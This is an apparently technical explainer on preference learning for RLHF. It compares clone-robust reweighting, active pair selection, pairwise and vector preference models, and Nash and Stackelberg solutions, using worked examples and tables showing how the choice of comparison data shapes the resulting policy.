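The clone-robust method of Procaccia and colleagues is a form of reweighting with a fixed target. It treats all possible answers as points in a region S of the embedding space. An answer's weight is the fraction of S that lies closer to it than to any other answer in the dataset, with ties split evenly. The method multiplies each pair's term in the likelihood by the weights of both answers, and multiplies each answer's penalty for a large score by that answer's weight.

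For example, three answers at the corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1) of a unit square have weights of 37.5%, 25% and 37.5%. Adding a near-copy of the last answer at (0.9, 1) reduces the original's weight to 2.5% and gives the copy 39.5%. Their combined weight is 42%, only slightly more than the original had alone, and the other two answers fall to 34% and 24%. If all four answers had equal weights, the two versions would make up half of the total.

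The fitted scores now rank answers by win rate, with each opponent counted according to its weight. In the earlier population with groups of 40%, 30% and 30%, an extra copy of C put B ahead of A. If A, B and C each start with a weight of one third, adding the copy splits C's third into two sixths. A's win rate stays at 0.53 and B's at 0.50, so A remains first. Procaccia and colleagues prove that the method satisfies their definition of robustness to approximate clones if annotators' rewards change only gradually with distance in the embedding space. In their test with descriptions of Paris, the average rewards for food, art and romance were about the same with and without the near-duplicates.

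The result depends on the measure of similarity. Suppose a number between 0 and 1 describes each answer in the 55–55–95 example. If the number measures length and A, B and C are at 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, their weights are 30%, 40% and 30%. C's weight is above the threshold of 1/9, so B ranks first. If the number measures formality and the answers are at 0.1, 0.85 and 0.95, the weights are 47.5%, 42.5% and 10%. C's weight is then below the threshold, so A ranks first. Both measures satisfy the theorem's condition, since it only requires some finite limit on how fast rewards can change.

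The choice of S matters for the same reason. In the Paris test, S was a cube in the embedding space, and other regions reportedly gave similar results. But most points in such a cube probably don't correspond to any text, so an answer can get a large weight because it lies near a big empty area.

The theory also assumes that annotators compare every pair, and it can't fill in a missing comparison. In practice, each answer usually appears in only one comparison, so Procaccia and colleagues suggest grouping similar answers into clusters and treating each cluster as one answer. Each cluster would then have more comparisons, but the clusters would again depend on a measure of similarity.

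### Choosing which pairs to label

Only new labels can fill in a missing pair. In the three-answer cycle, a modest number of new labels has little effect unless the team also gives them extra weight.

A team can compare all pairs equally often, which is called balanced coverage. This gives precise estimates for every gap, as in the earlier example with ten answers, but it can take many labels, since twenty answers to one prompt form 190 pairs. Active selection saves labels by choosing the pairs expected to be most informative. In the Bradley-Terry model, one comparison's information about a score gap is p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the first answer wins, so it is highest when p is 0.5. In the 55–55–95 example, it is about 0.25 for A–B and A–C but only about 0.05 for B–C. A team can also collect new comparisons of answers from the policy it is currently training.

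Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) analyse a version of the last approach in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*. In each round, the current policy writes one answer and the reference policy writes the other. An annotator picks the better one, and the team refits the reward model to all the data so far and computes the optimal policy for the refitted reward. If the class of reward models contains the true reward, the total shortfall over T rounds grows only in proportion to log T.

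This works because, with rewards between 0 and 1, the optimal policy can't make any answer more than exp(1/τ) times as likely as the reference policy does, so the reference policy will eventually produce any answer the trained policy might favour. Earlier methods added a bonus for uncertain answers to make sure they were explored. Wu and colleagues show that the bonus isn't necessary for a guarantee of the same order, and in their simulations the simpler method did about as well. But the guarantee weakens quickly as the penalty gets smaller, because the bound also contains the factor exp(1/τ), which is 2.7 at τ = 1 and about 22,000 at τ = 0.1.

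If the Bradley-Terry model holds and the compared pairs connect all the answers, these designs differ only in how many labels they need for a given precision. If the model does not hold, the best-fitting reward also depends on the design. The table shows this effect for the 55–55–95 annotators with unlimited data, a penalty strength of 0.1 and a reference policy that gives each answer probability 1/3.

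| How the team chooses pairs | Higher reward | Policy's probability of A |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All pairs equally often | B, by 0.44 | 1% |
| In proportion to p(1 − p) | B, by 0.05 | 38% |
| Both answers from the policy in the first row | A, by 0.20 | 88% |
| One from the current policy, one from the reference, all rounds pooled | B, by 0.10 | 27% |

The last row gives the values at which repeated rounds settle. B leads because it wins 95% of its comparisons with C, and active selection reduces that lead because it mostly skips those comparisons as uninformative. If the team compares B with C less than one seventh as often as each of the other pairs, A ranks first. A selection rule based only on statistical precision can therefore change which answer the policy prefers. The team can undo this by reweighting, but only if it recorded the probability of choosing each pair and never set that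 probability to zero.

### Predicting preferences pair by pair

A pairwise preference model takes a prompt and two answers and predicts which answer people prefer. It doesn't score the answers separately, so it can represent a cycle of preferences that no set of scores could reproduce. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* trains such a model by maximum likelihood, and the loss is the same weighted sum of misfits as before. But a sufficiently flexible model can reduce every misfit to zero, which makes the weights irrelevant. In the cycle with few A–C comparisons, such a model would predict the correct 2/3 majority for all three pairs, given unlimited data.

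This flexibility has drawbacks. Comparing 20 answers with each other takes 190 predictions instead of 20 scores. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also notes that models that read two answers one after the other can change their prediction when the order is swapped, even after training on shuffled orders.

One remedy is to give each answer a vector instead of a single score. In two dimensions, the log-odds that people prefer A to B are the product of the two vectors' lengths and the sine of the angle from A to B. Swapping A and B changes the sign, so the predicted probabilities of preferring A and preferring B add up to 100%. Three vectors spaced 120 degrees apart, each with a length of 0.89, reproduce the three-answer cycle exactly. If all the vectors have the same second coordinate, the formula reduces to the Bradley-Terry model.

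On four datasets that the researchers built to contain cycles, the vector model predicted every preference correctly, while the Bradley-Terry reward model was right 50% to 63% of the time. Any scores must get at least one preference in a three-answer cycle wrong, so a reward model could get at most two thirds right if all three are tested equally often. On RewardBench, a general test of reward models, the vector model improved average accuracy from 74.9% to 82.3% with a small base model and from 90.6% to 91.9% with a larger one.

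The effect on trained policies was less clear. Zhang and colleagues compared the two kinds of model in four settings on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark. After three rounds of training, the vector model's policies had higher raw win rates in all four, by 0.7 to 4.1 percentage points. They also wrote longer answers, and their win rates were 1.4 to 4.5 points lower after the benchmark's adjustment for length.

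### Nash and Stackelberg solutions

Without scores, there is no reward to maximise. Nash learning instead looks for a policy that no other beats more than half the time. For the three-answer cycle with no penalty, let a, b and c be the policy's probabilities of A, B and C. Its win rate minus one half is

- (c − b)/6 against A,
- (a − c)/6 against B,
- (b − a)/6 against C.

None of these can be negative, so c ≥ b, a ≥ c and b ≥ a. All three must therefore be equal, so the Nash policy gives each answer a third of the time.

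If the groups differ in size but each contains less than half of the annotators, the Nash policy gives each answer a probability proportional to the majority margin between the other two. For example, if the groups contain 45%, 45% and 10% of annotators, then 90% prefer B to C, while the other two majorities are 55%. The Nash policy then answers A 80% of the time and B and C 10% each. B's large win over C raises A's probability because it makes C, the only answer that beats A, a poor choice.

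Pásztor and colleagues propose a different game, called a Stackelberg game. A Leader gives an answer, and a Follower sees it and tries to give one that people prefer. In the cycle, the Follower's best reply is C to A, A to B and B to C. The Leader therefore picks the answer that does best against its strongest opponent. Only the first group of annotators prefers A to C, so A's worst result equals that group's share of the annotators. Likewise, B's and C's worst results equal the shares of the second and third groups, so the Leader gives the favourite answer of the largest group. If the groups are equal in size, all three answers are equally good for the Leader.

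The methods can give different results for the same annotators. When the annotators fall into groups of 40%, 35% and 25%, the Leader always answers A, while the Nash policy answers A 50% of the time, B 20% and C 30%. A reward model ranks B first if it is trained on equal numbers of comparisons for every pair. The Leader's choice switches abruptly from A to B when the second group becomes larger than the first, whereas the Nash probabilities change gradually.

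The Follower helps when one person asks for several answers. Suppose the groups are equal in size and a user from the first group wants A. Two samples from the Nash policy include A 56% of the time, and three samples include it 70% of the time. If the Follower instead generates each later answer as a reply to the previous one, the figures are 67% and 100%, because its replies go through the whole cycle.

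For the 55–55–95 annotators, both methods choose A when there is no penalty, no matter how common C is in the data. They avoid the reversal by always choosing a Condorcet winner when one exists, even one as divisive as A.

A penalty brings back some dependence on the answer pool through the reference policy. Under a strong penalty, the Nash policy stays close to the reference, so an answer's probability depends mainly on how often it beats the reference's answers. If the reference policy gives each of the three answers a third of the time, the Nash policy gives B more often than A whenever the penalty strength is above 0.18.

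Koriyama and Liang (2026), in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, prove that when the part of the preferences that no scores can reproduce is small, the Nash policy is close to an ordinary RLHF policy whose reward is each answer's average advantage over answers from the reference policy. Cycles add a correction, most of which appears by the second step of their algorithm. If preferences between answers fit the Bradley-Terry model as closely as Xing found for votes between chatbots, switching to Nash learning may matter mainly because it replaces an accidental comparison distribution with a reference policy the developer knows.

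### What the trials compare

Pásztor and colleagues used each method to train a language model with 0.5 billion parameters on prompts from HelpSteer2. They then used a preference model, estimated from that dataset's human ratings, to compare the resulting answers.

| Method | Preference over the starting model | Preference over the RLHF model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RLHF | 0.593 | – |
| Nash | 0.721 | 0.607 |
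| Stackelberg Leader | 0.734 | 0.613 |
| Stackelberg Follower | 0.800 | 0.656 |

The Leader and the Nash policy were almost level in direct comparison, at 0.503 to 0.497. The Follower did better than both, but it writes its answer after seeing a first attempt. A second attempt doesn't help by itself. When the researchers asked the RLHF model to improve its own answers, the preference model favoured the new version only 40% of the time.

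The comparison somewhat favours the game-based methods. The researchers chose each method's settings by how strongly its outputs were preferred over the starting model's, which is also the measure in the table's first column. They tried 45 combinations of settings for Nash learning and 27 for the Stackelberg method, but only 9 for RLHF. The gaps between the methods are probably too large for this uneven search to explain entirely.

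More importantly, these trials compare algorithms without varying which pairs the training data contain, so they don't test whether the game-based methods are less sensitive to the comparison distribution. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* reports trials on text summaries with a similar limitation. In comparisons judged by another language model, the best Nash policy beat the RLHF policy about 60% of the time, but the paper cautions that this isn't a fair test because the two methods rely on different learned models, whose quality may differ.

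### Whether the solution depends on the dataset

Pásztor and colleagues call the Nash solution "dataset-independent", in contrast to RLHF. This is true in their example because they calculate it from the known preference probabilities of all three pairs, so the frequency of each comparison doesn't matter. But the proof in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* covers only pairs that the data-generating policies can produce. If annotators never compare A with C, the preference model still outputs a probability for that pair, but no label constrains it directly.

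The vector model can leave the prediction for a pair that was never compared undetermined. Suppose all vectors have length 1 and the model has learned from unlimited data that two thirds of people prefer A to B and two thirds prefer B to C. The angle between A and B can be either 44 or 136 degrees, because both have the same sine, and so can the angle between B and C. Depending on the combination, the model predicts that 73%, 50% or 27% prefer A to C. All of these fit the training data perfectly, so the result would depend on the starting point of training or on similar answers to other prompts.

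The game's solution then depends on the prediction:

| Predicted preference for A over C | Nash probabilities of A, B and C | Leader's answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 80%, as in the Bradley-Terry model | 100%, 0%, 0% | A |
| 73% | 100%, 0%, 0% | A |
| 40% | 38%, 23%, 38% | A |
| 33%, the true value | 33%, 33%, 33% | Any |
| 27% | 30%, 41%, 30% | B or C |

If the preference model extrapolates as a reward model would, the Nash policy always answers A, which is the same mistake RLHF makes with this dataset.

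Rare pairs cause a milder form of the problem. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* acknowledges that with finite data or an imperfect model, the learned preferences may still depend on the data distribution, because accuracy depends on the amount of data near each pair. Suppose the team knows the A–B and B–C preferences precisely but has only nine A–C comparisons. There is a 14% chance that A wins most of them, and a model that reproduces the observed share would then lead to a Nash policy that always answers A. With more A–C comparisons, this chance shrinks towards zero, even if the other pairs remain far more common. A reward model fitted under the same uneven sampling would still rank A first.
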